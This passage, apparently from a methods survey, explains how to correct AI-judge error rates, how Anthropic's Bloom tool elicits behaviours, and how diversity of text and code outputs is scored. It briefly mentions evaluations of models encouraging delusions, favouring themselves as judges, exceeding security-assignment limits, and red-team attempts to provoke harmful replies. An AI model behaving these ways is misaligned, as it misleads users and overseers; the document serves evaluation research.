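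Very few audits could distinguish a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 12%. To estimate a rate of 10% with a margin of ±2 points, people would have to label about 860 harmless replies and compare their labels with the judge's.

Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and point out that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The switch occurs at a true rate of f / (f + 1 − s), which is 25% for the judge in the example. This makes good systems look worse in both uses of the template. If 2% of a target model's replies are harmful, the judge flags 11.2%. If 90% of a generator's test cases fit the request, a judge with the same error rates marks only 64% as fitting.

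Lee and colleagues also show how uncertain the corrected rate is. Let n be the number of replies that the judge scores, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people have labelled in order to measure f and s. The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(p) = [ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

In the example, 1000 scored replies, plus 200 labelled harmless and 50 labelled harmful, give a 95% interval from 0 to about 12.5%. This interval leaves out a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend. Increasing the labelled harmless replies to 1000 narrows the interval to between 0.3% and 9.7%. Labelling more harmful replies would barely narrow it further, because the factor p² makes their term tiny. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling around ten replies of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to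 divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator and its distribution in large samples. The result assumes that the labelled replies and the replies under test are independent samples, so an auditor who tunes and measures the judge on the replies under test can't rely on it.

The correction fixes the rate but doesn't show which flagged replies are false alarms, and these distort the diversity score. In the example, the judge flags 13 replies in every 100, of which on average 3.5 are harmful and 9.5 are harmless. If the auditor compares random pairs of flagged replies, only about 7% of the pairs consist of two harmful ones, so the score mostly measures the variety of the judge's mistakes. People therefore need to check the flagged replies before anyone measures their diversity. This checking is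 manageable when few replies are flagged.

A simpler correction is to multiply the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies it to methods for provoking harmful replies. The success rates of several methods fell considerably, and in one comparison the method with the highest raw rate had the lowest corrected rate. This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add the harmful replies that the judge missed. In the example above, it gives 3.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

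*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a security assignment, calibrated its AI judge against 100 runs that people had labelled. It reports the uncorrected estimate separately from the analyses that allow for the judge's errors, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the correction. That seems better than publishing only a corrected figure, since a two-point change in f can alter that figure by a factor of three.

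### One judge, several models

Auditors may be able to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them, instead of labelling hundreds of replies for every new model. Lee and colleagues prove that this can work even if the new replies contain a very different proportion of harmful ones, so people can collect harmful examples on purpose rather than wait for a well-behaved model to produce them. But the proof requires that the judge's chance of error depend only on whether a reply is truly harmful, not on which model wrote it.

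Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. Two models each produce harmful replies 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but it reports a rate of 60% for one model and 46% for the other. These numbers imply a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30% on the first model, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. If an auditor corrects the second model's result with the error rates from the first, the estimate is (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 27%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected 46%.

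The example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that such differences occur. One earlier study found that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made this mistake with other models.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how wrong the estimates can be with real answers. The judge had to recognise correct exam answers instead of harmful ones, but the mathematics is the same. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction with shared error rates, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded zero by a wide margin.

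The reason is the formula's denominator, s − f, called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. Fiedler estimated it at 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. When two models differ in J, a shared correction is biased, and dividing by a small J magnifies the bias.

Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the average of a human-labelled sample of each model's own answers and uses the judge's scores only to refine that average. On biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true figure. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's hit rate, false-alarm rate and J, with intervals, and weakening the claim when they look bad.

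Fiedler also recommends comparing J across models, but as a warning sign, not as proof that sharing a correction is safe. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.6 for both models, but the shared correction still fails because the models' hit rates differ by the same amount as their false-alarm rates. An auditor should therefore compare s and f separately. If the audit concerns a single system, people should label a sample of that system's own outputs, since error rates measured on another model may not apply.

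### Bloom, the closest existing practice

Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. It is a useful comparison because it has a counterpart for most of the five parts. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) doesn't present the tool as a version of the AC-GAN scores, so the comparison that follows is an interpretation.

The user starts by describing a behaviour, such as encouraging a person's delusions, and can add sample conversations. Bloom then works in four stages:

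1. Understanding: an AI agent turns the description into a detailed account of what to measure and why it matters.
2. Ideation: an agent writes scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. Each includes a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the target model.
3. Rollout: an agent acts out each scenario with the target model, playing the user and inventing the responses of any software tools.
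4. Judgment: an AI judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and a "meta-judge" then assesses the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. In the template's terms, the behaviour is the requested class, the judge is the recogniser, and the elicitation rate is the target model's discriminability. This rate should be low for an unwanted behaviour. Unlike AC-GAN, Bloom usually creates situations in which the behaviour might appear instead of asking for it outright, so the rate also depends on how well another model sets up those situations.

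Gupta and colleagues published rates for 16 models on four behaviours, using three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour. According to Anthropic's announcement, the rate for encouraging delusions was 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. When the rate is 0.00, a diversity score for the target's failures can't be calculated because there are no failures to compare.

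#### Can it tell models apart?

To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues created ten altered models by instructing an ordinary Claude model to behave oddly, such as by defending the moral worth of objects. They hid the instructions from the agent running the conversations and from the judge. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its unaltered baseline, and did this three times. Bloom distinguished the altered model from its baseline in nine of the ten pairs. In Anthropic's published chart, defending objects rose from nearly 0% at baseline to around 70%, and undue deference to users rose from about 0% to around 44%.

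The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the conversations and concluded that the baseline model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to find. That explanation is plausible, but it also shows the intended alteration wasn't a reliable guide to how the model would behave.

This was a fairly easy test, because each altered model's instructions used the same description of the behaviour that Bloom received, and most of the resulting differences were large. It shows that Bloom can detect a strong tendency that matches the user's description, but not that a model with an elicitation rate of 20% behaves that way in 20% of real conversations, or that Bloom would detect a rise from 2% to 4%.

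#### How good is the judge?

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 AI judges. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the Claude judges had an advantage because the team refined the instructions by looking at those models' mistakes.

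A Spearman correlation compares rankings, and is 1 if two sets of scores put the conversations in the same order. It therefore can't supply the hit rate and false-alarm rate that the correction needs. If a judge scored every conversation two points higher than a person would, the correlation could still be perfect, but many conversations could move over the threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by sorting the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1 and people agreed most in the low and high groups.

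Forty conversations are also too few for the correction. If people had judged the behaviour absent in 20 of them, a false-alarm rate of 10% would have a margin of about ±13 points. A sample this small also can't show whether the judge makes the same mistakes with every target model, which matters because Claude Opus 4.1 judged the 16-model comparison and Claude models scored lowest overall. The result may well be right, but error rates for each developer's models would make it more convincing.

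#### What does the diversity setting control?

Bloom's diversity setting applies to the scenarios, not to the target model's replies. With 50 conversations and a setting of 0.2, the ideation agent writes ten distinct scenarios and then four variations of each. More diversity is better in a generator of test cases like this one.

To check the meta-judge, Gupta and colleagues generated six sets of 50 conversations about delusions, each with different settings, and had it rate the diversity of each set from 1 to 10. The ratings closely followed the settings. The meta-judge can therefore distinguish a set with many near-copies from one with few, much as MS-SSIM can identify a collapsed class. The check doesn't show whether 50 distinct scenarios cover the situations in which people would encounter the behaviour in practice, because a varied set can still miss an important kind of situation.

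The choice of scenarios also affects how much evidence a set of conversations provides. When Gupta and colleagues repeated or slightly varied a scenario, some scenarios nearly always brought out the behaviour, others almost never did, and those in between gave unstable results. Four variations of a scenario that nearly always brings out the behaviour therefore provide much less evidence than four new scenarios. An auditor who treats 50 conversations from ten scenarios as 50 independent observations will get an uncertainty interval that is too narrow.

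#### How much depends on the models inside Bloom?

The model used for the ideation stage can change the questions that the target receives. Gupta and colleagues had different models write scenarios for a test of political bias. GPT-5 produced mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. An auditor who used only one of these models might mistake an effect of its questions for a property of the target.

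The scores also depend on which model runs the conversations. Gupta and colleagues held the scenarios fixed and tried four models in this role on some of the altered models. One alteration made the target grow peppier as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 running the conversations, the altered model scored about one point higher than its baseline on the ten-point scale, compared with about six points higher with the other three. The target models were the same each time, so a low elicitation rate can mean that the model running the conversations was poor at bringing out the behaviour.

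Rankings are usually more stable than the rates themselves. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when acting as a judge, and measured the ranking's stability with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the order never changes. It was 0.66 when they varied the number of sample conversations and 0.63 when they varied conversation length, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluator did. Sonnet 4.5 came out as the least biased in nearly every configuration, but the other three changed places considerably, so the description of the rankings in Anthropic's announcement as largely consistent holds only for Sonnet 4.5.

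Gupta and colleagues recommend always citing a Bloom result with its configuration file, which records the description of the behaviour, the models and the other settings. This amounts to publishing the sampling rule. Others can then repeat the measurement, but they can't determine from the file which configuration gives the right answer.

#### The missing reference set

AC-GAN's accuracy was judged against real images, and Bloom has nothing equivalent. Gupta and colleagues name the lack of ground truth as a key difficulty, since usually nobody knows how common a behaviour is in the models being tested. They can say whether the measured rate should rise or fall in their altered models, but they have no known frequency to compare it with.

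An auditor could easily fill part of the gap by assembling a set of human-labelled conversations in which exactly 5% contain the behaviour, then checking what rate the judge reports. This would test the judgment stage the way real images tested Inception.

The other stages are harder to test. How often a model flatters its users depends on who they are and what they say, whereas a photograph of a zebra has the same correct label for every user. Auditors would therefore have to choose a population of conversations, such as a month of a product's real traffic, and have people label a sample to measure a reference frequency. If the behaviour occurred in one conversation in 1000, the labellers would need to read about 15,000 conversations to find the 15 examples that yield 100 pairs.

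## Do the scores carry over to text generators?

The closest counterpart to AC-GAN in text is a language model that generates text with a requested attribute, such as positive sentiment or low toxicity. For years researchers scored such text much as Odena and colleagues scored images, with a classifier for the attribute and a measure of how varied the outputs were.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is a good example. It steers GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with two helper models. For sentiment, one helper had learned from positive film reviews and the other from negative ones. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate token a score. DExperts adjusts that score:

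adjusted score = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is GPT-2's score for the token, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores from the positive and negative helpers. A token becomes more likely when z⁺ is higher than z⁻. α sets the steering strength, much like the guidance scale of a diffusion model. For toxicity, the positive helper was trained on harmless online comments and the negative helper on toxic ones.

| Measurement | GPT-2 | DExperts |
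|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of neutral prompts | 50% | 94% |
| Variety of wording in the sentiment test | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 | 52% | 12.8% |
| Variety of wording in the toxicity test | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Steering hardly changed the variety of wording, which is the number of different two-word phrases divided by the length of the text. But the text became less fluent in the sentiment test. Its perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is according to a larger language model, rose from 29 to 46, and neither of the two scores reflects this change.

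People also saw a smaller improvement in toxicity than the table suggests. When they compared single continuations, they rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. The table is based on the worst of 25 continuations, whereas most single continuations from either model were probably harmless.

### Toxicity classifiers

The toxicity figures come from Perspective API, Jigsaw's online service for estimating how likely people are to find a text toxic. The comments used to train the toxicity helpers also came from a Jigsaw collection, so the steering and the scoring may share some blind spots. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) had gone further by steering the text directly with an attribute classifier. *Air-Decoding* (2023) trained classifiers for scoring and reported their accuracy on held-out reviews and news, 98.53% for sentiment and 95.57% for topic. These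 figures provide a reference point, as real photographs did for Inception, but they don't measure how well the classifiers perform on text from a steered model.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a large difference between automatic toxicity scores and human judgments. They removed toxic documents from a model's training data, discarded toxic outputs and steered the model with a classifier. Together, these methods reduced the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 87% to 8%, as measured by Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity, but after the strongest interventions, they considered most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

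A high share of false alarms is expected when harm is rare, but the errors also followed a pattern. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". That model had also become worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. AC-GAN avoided ambiguous images, which was a similar loss, and counting different phrases is unlikely to reveal this kind of loss.

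A classifier can also change while the text stays the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a widely used set of about 100,000 prompts that Perspective had first scored by September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell 46% (the paper gives 49%), from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored old outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place.

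Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their outputs with the date they were scored, and benchmark maintainers to rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model. Auditors who use an AI judge through an online service should probably do the same, because the developer may update the judge without notice.

### What AI judges have changed

An attribute classifier can recognise only the classes in its training data, but an AI judge can work from a written definition, so an auditor can add a class by describing it. The auditor does not need labelled examples to train the judge, but still needs them to test it, because AI judges also make mistakes.

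*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared safety judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial evaluations, in which someone tries to get around a model's safeguards. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. They may do better on ordinary conversations, but audits often include adversarial tests.

A judge's errors can depend on a reply's style as well as its content, so its error rates can differ between models that write in different styles. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that small changes, such as a different output style, raised a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points.

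Answer length also influences judges' verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose correctly when the longer answer was more complete. The judges also varied in how much they favored their own model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that this preference is hard to measure, since a judge may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better. The same paper describes position bias, in which changing the order of two answers changes the verdict. An auditor who asks for a label on one reply at a time avoids position bias, but not necessarily the other biases.

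AI judges also seem weakest on borderline cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human quality ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions. AI judges' ratings followed the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that how much judges disagree depends on the safety criterion and the kind of harm. A judge's average error rate may therefore be wrong for each class in an audit.

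### Four replacements for MS-SSIM

Text has no single counterpart to MS-SSIM. The four main options can give different answers even for very short texts, as these three sentences show:

- A: Take the tablets with food.
- B: Take the tablets without food.
- C: Swallow these pills during a meal.

**Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The score is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. Sentences A and B have ten words in total, six of them different, so their score for single words is 6/10 = 0.6. A and C have eleven words, all different, so they score 1.

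**Self-BLEU.** BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a reference text. Self-BLEU uses the other generated texts as references, so a high value means little diversity, as with MS-SSIM. Sentence A shares four of its five words with B, and two of its four two-word phrases. BLEU combines such shares by a geometric mean, which gives √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63. A and C share nothing and score 0. (The usual version also includes three- and four-word phrases.)

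**Embedding distance.** A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with related meanings should get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The distance is 1 minus the similarity. If two texts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.8 and their distance is 0.2. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of texts.

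**Judged similarity of ideas.** A person, an AI judge or a trained classifier decides whether two texts express the same idea, and the score is the number of different ideas. A and C give the same advice and B gives the opposite, so the three sentences contain two ideas.

| Pair | Distinct words | Self-BLEU | Different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.63 | 2 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |

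A and C differ more in wording than A and B do, but less in meaning, which is what matters for a patient.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) put the count of ideas into practice in *NoveltyBench*. They treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,000 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on them. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group, and the answer starts a new group if none matches.

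The classifier's accuracy on 100 further pairs was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix. Its errors can add up, since an idea counts as new only if the classifier finds no match with any existing group. If the classifier wrongly declared a match in 10% of comparisons, then with five existing groups it would recognise a new idea as new only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time.

### Which measures agree with people?

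Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, built a test in which the right answer was known. Crowd workers wrote five replies to a prompt with content as different as possible. They then rephrased one of these replies five times, producing a set with varied wording but only one idea. A good measure of diversity in meaning should separate the two kinds of set. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the kind of set.

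| Task | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings for a story | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Replies to a comment | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Completions of a three-word opening | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Human ratings were best at every task. Embeddings came fairly close, and distinct n-grams did poorly.

Embeddings did less well in a newer paper, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 90 pairs of chatbot answers. The similarity of whole-answer embeddings correlated at 0.42 with human ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61, and even plain BLEU reached 0.54. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity only 2 out of 5. Answers to the same question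 share a topic, and a whole-answer embedding responds strongly to topic.

Human ratings are also flawed because bad writing can make a varied set of texts seem less diverse. Tevet and Berant noticed this in pilot tests and told raters to ignore quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human raters put one method 31% ahead of another in diversity, while the automatic score put it 10.5% ahead. The gap may be due to the second method's stories being worse. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) used AI ratings instead, partly because of this problem and partly to save money.

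It is unclear whether AI ratings are a good substitute for human ratings. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared an AI judge with people on 18 prompts and describes the results as highly correlated. The judge and the people preferred the same model on 16 of the prompts, but the correlation between the 18 pairs of published scores is only about 0.4. The judge could tell which model was more varied overall, but was much less reliable at identifying the prompts where the difference was large.

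Different measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same texts. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, the average distances were almost equal, at 0.825 and 0.824. With an embedding of style, they were 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. An auditor who measured only the variety of ideas would therefore miss a serious lack of variety in the models' style.

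Text length can also distort the results. Longer texts repeat common words such as "the" more often, which lowers the proportion of distinct n-grams. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) scored 500 news articles by adding up the proportions of distinct phrases for lengths of one to four words, which gives a maximum score of 4. The full articles scored 2.64, and their first three sentences alone scored 3.04.

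Cutting all texts to the length of the shortest removes this effect, but it discards material, and adding a source with shorter texts means scoring everything again. Self-BLEU depended much less on length. Auditors should report the average length in any case, especially if one model writes much longer texts than another.

### Temperature and the choice of setting

A single model can produce many different pairs of scores. Most language models have a temperature setting, τ, that controls how random their choice of the next token is. If a token has probability p at τ = 1, its probability at another temperature is proportional to p^(1/τ). For example, if two candidates have probabilities of 90% and 10% at τ = 1, these become about 99% and 1% at τ = 0.5, and 75% and 25% at τ = 2.

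Raising the temperature makes the text more varied, but raising it too far produces nonsense that no longer belongs to the requested class. Tevet and Berant asked a model to end a story about a fire next door. At a temperature of 0.25, four of the five endings were "It was a fire." At 1.1, one ending was "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was." Current models stay coherent at higher temperatures, but the trade-off between variety and coherence remains.

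A difference in temperature can look like a difference between models. Suppose model A writes the requested kind of text 90% of the time with a diversity of 0.30 at a temperature of 0.7, and 80% of the time with a diversity of 0.40 at 1.0. Model B, tested only at 1.0, scores 85% and 0.35. B looks more accurate and less varied than A at the same temperature, but its scores are halfway between A's two results, so A could probably match them at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0.

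Researchers can avoid this by measuring each model at many temperatures and comparing the curves. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) took this approach, and for most of its methods it raised the temperature until the text became unintelligible. Its AI judge often rated low-quality text as less diverse, so a diversity curve based on such ratings may fall again at high temperatures.

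For an audit of a finished product, it is simpler to use the setting its users get. The result then describes the product but doesn't show whether the model could do better at another setting.

The scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics. When the prompt told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, a measure of how many dimensions the embeddings use rose from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues had more success by showing three models their earlier answers and asking for a different one, which made the models' answers about as diverse as people's.

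### How alike are the answers of language models?

NoveltyBench contains 1,100 prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a riddle. Zhang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers per prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. Larger models often gave fewer different answers. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters averaged 6.7, while Llama 3.1 with 405 billion averaged 3.2.

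Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts as a human baseline, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. When asked to name a Fields Medal winner, they named seven different mathematicians, while four of five published GPT-4o answers named Maryam Mirzakhani. Zhang and colleagues expect this baseline to understate human diversity, since all eight worked or studied at one institution. But people who answer their own diversity benchmark may try harder than usual to be original.

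Jiang and colleagues also compared models with each other. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, drew 50 answers per request from each, and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases for answers from the same model, and ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 between different models. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. The name "Artificial Hivemind" refers to this sameness within and between models.

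The similarity values are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some of the sameness is real, but an embedding similarity of 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

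These requests also lack a human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, 80.5% of the models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time used a river. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might concentrate on it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Qiu and colleagues separate content from wording. They compared 18 models on 279 prompts and placed the distance between models on a scale from 0, as far apart as answers to random prompts, to 1, as close as two answers from the same model:

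N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

For embeddings, the three distances were 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, so N was 0.91. For BLEU, N was only 0.34. Different models therefore tend to say similar things in different words. Qiu and colleagues also followed five model families from 2024 to 2026. Of the measures that changed significantly, 17 of 22 showed answers from the same model becoming more alike, but 14 of 21 showed answers from different models becoming less alike. An auditor who relied on embeddings alone would miss this growing difference between models.

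These results differ from what Odena and colleagues saw in AC-GAN, where the classes with little variety were mostly ones the generator had failed to learn. In NoveltyBench, the small Llama model gave the most varied answers but scored lower than the 405-billion-parameter model on a measure that combines novelty with quality, so many of its different answers must have been poor. A capable language model can answer well and still give nearly the same answer each time. Training can also move the two scores in opposite directions. In automated test generation, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that success rose while variety fell to about 0.62 of its starting level.

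## Do the scores carry over to code generators?

For a code generator, a class can be either a task, such as sorting a list of names, or a type of security weakness, such as a password written into the code where others can read it. Running a program usually shows whether it does the task and so belongs to the class, which gives code a recogniser that images and prose lack. But a program can pass every test of its task and still be easy to attack, so recognising a weakness takes other methods.

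### Running the program

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured the quality and variety of generated programs together by running them. They took 108 programming competition problems and removed the instructions on what to compute, leaving a description of the input, an example and the name of the function to write. One prompt describes up to 30 data sets of four real numbers each and leaves open what to compute from them. The researchers sampled 32 programs per prompt and ran each one in an isolated environment on a fixed set of at least ten test inputs.

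A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something for every test input. Its meaning is the list of its outputs, so two valid programs with the same list count as the same program. The main score, which the paper calls effective semantic diversity, is:

diversity = number of different output lists among the valid programs / number of programs drawn

If 20 of the 32 programs are valid and produce 8 different lists, the score is 8/32, or 25%.

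Validity replaces discriminability here, but it is a weak test of whether a program belongs to its class. A function that ignores its input and always returns 0 is valid for all 108 tasks. An auditor with a specific task in mind would also check that the outputs are correct.

Whether two programs count as different depends on the test inputs. If one program adds the numbers from 1 to n and another adds their squares, both return 0 for n = 0 and 1 for n = 1, so only a test with a larger n distinguishes them. Shypula and colleagues accept that their tests may miss such differences because this error can only make the programs look less varied than they are.

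Their method can also count programs as different when they mean the same thing. It compares the data type of each output as well as its value, so a program that returns the number 3 counts as different from one that returns the text "3". A program that returns random numbers would even count as different from an exact copy of itself. In a second experiment, the researchers accepted only lists of fewer than 1000 whole numbers, which removes most differences in format, and the results were broadly the same.

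Another drawback of tests, which AC-GAN's classifier shared, is that developers often train models against them. Jangra and Muresan (2026) note in *DivAlgo* that much of the work on code models rewards programs for passing tests, and that this often leads a model to repeat the same few implementations. An auditor should therefore write new tests and expect high discriminability to come with low diversity.

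### More working programs, but more alike

Shypula and colleagues studied how training affects variety. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually train it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and many then use preference tuning, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The table shows the effect of preference tuning compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. The differences are measured in standard deviations, and those above 0.8 or below -0.8 count as large.

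| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +0.97 | – |
| Variety of behaviour | +0.77 | −1.31 |
| Variety of syntax | −1.30 | about −0.3, not significant |

Compared with base models, preference-tuned models also produced more distinct valid programs, with a difference of +1.29.

The two signs in the row for behaviour don't contradict each other. Suppose one model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, with 8 different behaviours, and another writes 28 valid programs, with 12 behaviours. The second model gives its user more distinct working programs, although any two of its working programs are more likely to behave alike. Someone collecting varied test programs cares about the total number of distinct behaviours, while someone looking for mode collapse cares about how varied the valid programs are.

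The syntax row suggests that much of the variety that seemed to disappear had come from failed programs. A program can be syntactically valid and still crash, so many invalid programs have a syntax to compare. Embeddings were misleading in the same way. By that measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was the most varied of three Llama models, although very few of its programs ran.

### When failures count as variety

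The share of distinct programs has a flaw of its own. A model has a limited stock of behaviours, so repeats accumulate as the sample grows and the share falls towards zero. This makes it unsuitable for comparing only the valid programs, whose number differs between models. For that comparison, Shypula and colleagues used the share of pairs that differ:

pairwise diversity = number of differing pairs / (K(K − 1)/2)

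K is the number of programs. If a fraction π_k of a model's programs have behaviour k, this score approaches 1 − Σπ_k² in large samples. That is the probability that two randomly chosen programs behave differently.

The printed rule for pairs treats two invalid programs as the same, and two valid programs as the same if their outputs match. Every other pair counts as different, including a valid program paired with an invalid one. The table applies both formulas to some sets of ten programs.

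| Ten programs | Share of distinct valid programs | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All valid and identical | 1/10 | 0/45 |
| Five valid and identical, five invalid | 1/10 | 25/45 |
| All valid, five each of two behaviours | 2/10 | 25/45 |
| Five valid and all different, five invalid | 5/10 | 35/45 |

In the second row, each of the five valid programs differs from each of the five invalid ones, which makes 25 differing pairs. So if half of a model's identical programs start to crash, its pairwise diversity rises from 0 to 0.56. The model then has the same score as one that reliably writes two different working programs.

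The February 2026 version of the paper keeps this rule. The published comparisons avoid the problem because they apply the pairwise formula only to sets of valid programs, which contain no mixed pairs. An auditor who used the formula on all outputs would give a model credit for failing. The auditor can fix this by counting a pair only when both programs are valid and differ from each other, which lowers the score in the second row to 0/45.

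A combined score can hide information even when failures add nothing to it. Chon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, multiply the two quantities:

DPass@K = pass rate × (1 − average similarity of the correct programs)

A model that passes 90% of the time with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A model that passes only 20% of the time with a similarity of 0.1 gets the same score, but an auditor would treat this unreliable, varied model very differently from the reliable, repetitive one. It is better to publish the pass rate and the diversity of the passing programs as separate numbers.

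### When every correct program gives the same output

Most programming tasks have a right answer. All correct programs then return the same outputs on the tests, and their variety can lie only in how they work. Take a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and compare it with three others:

| Compared with the loop | Syntax, ignoring names | Outputs for n = 0 to 10 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
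| The same loop with other variable names | Same | Same | Same |
| The formula n(n + 1)/2 | Different | Same | Different |
| A loop that adds the squares | Nearly the same | Different | Same |

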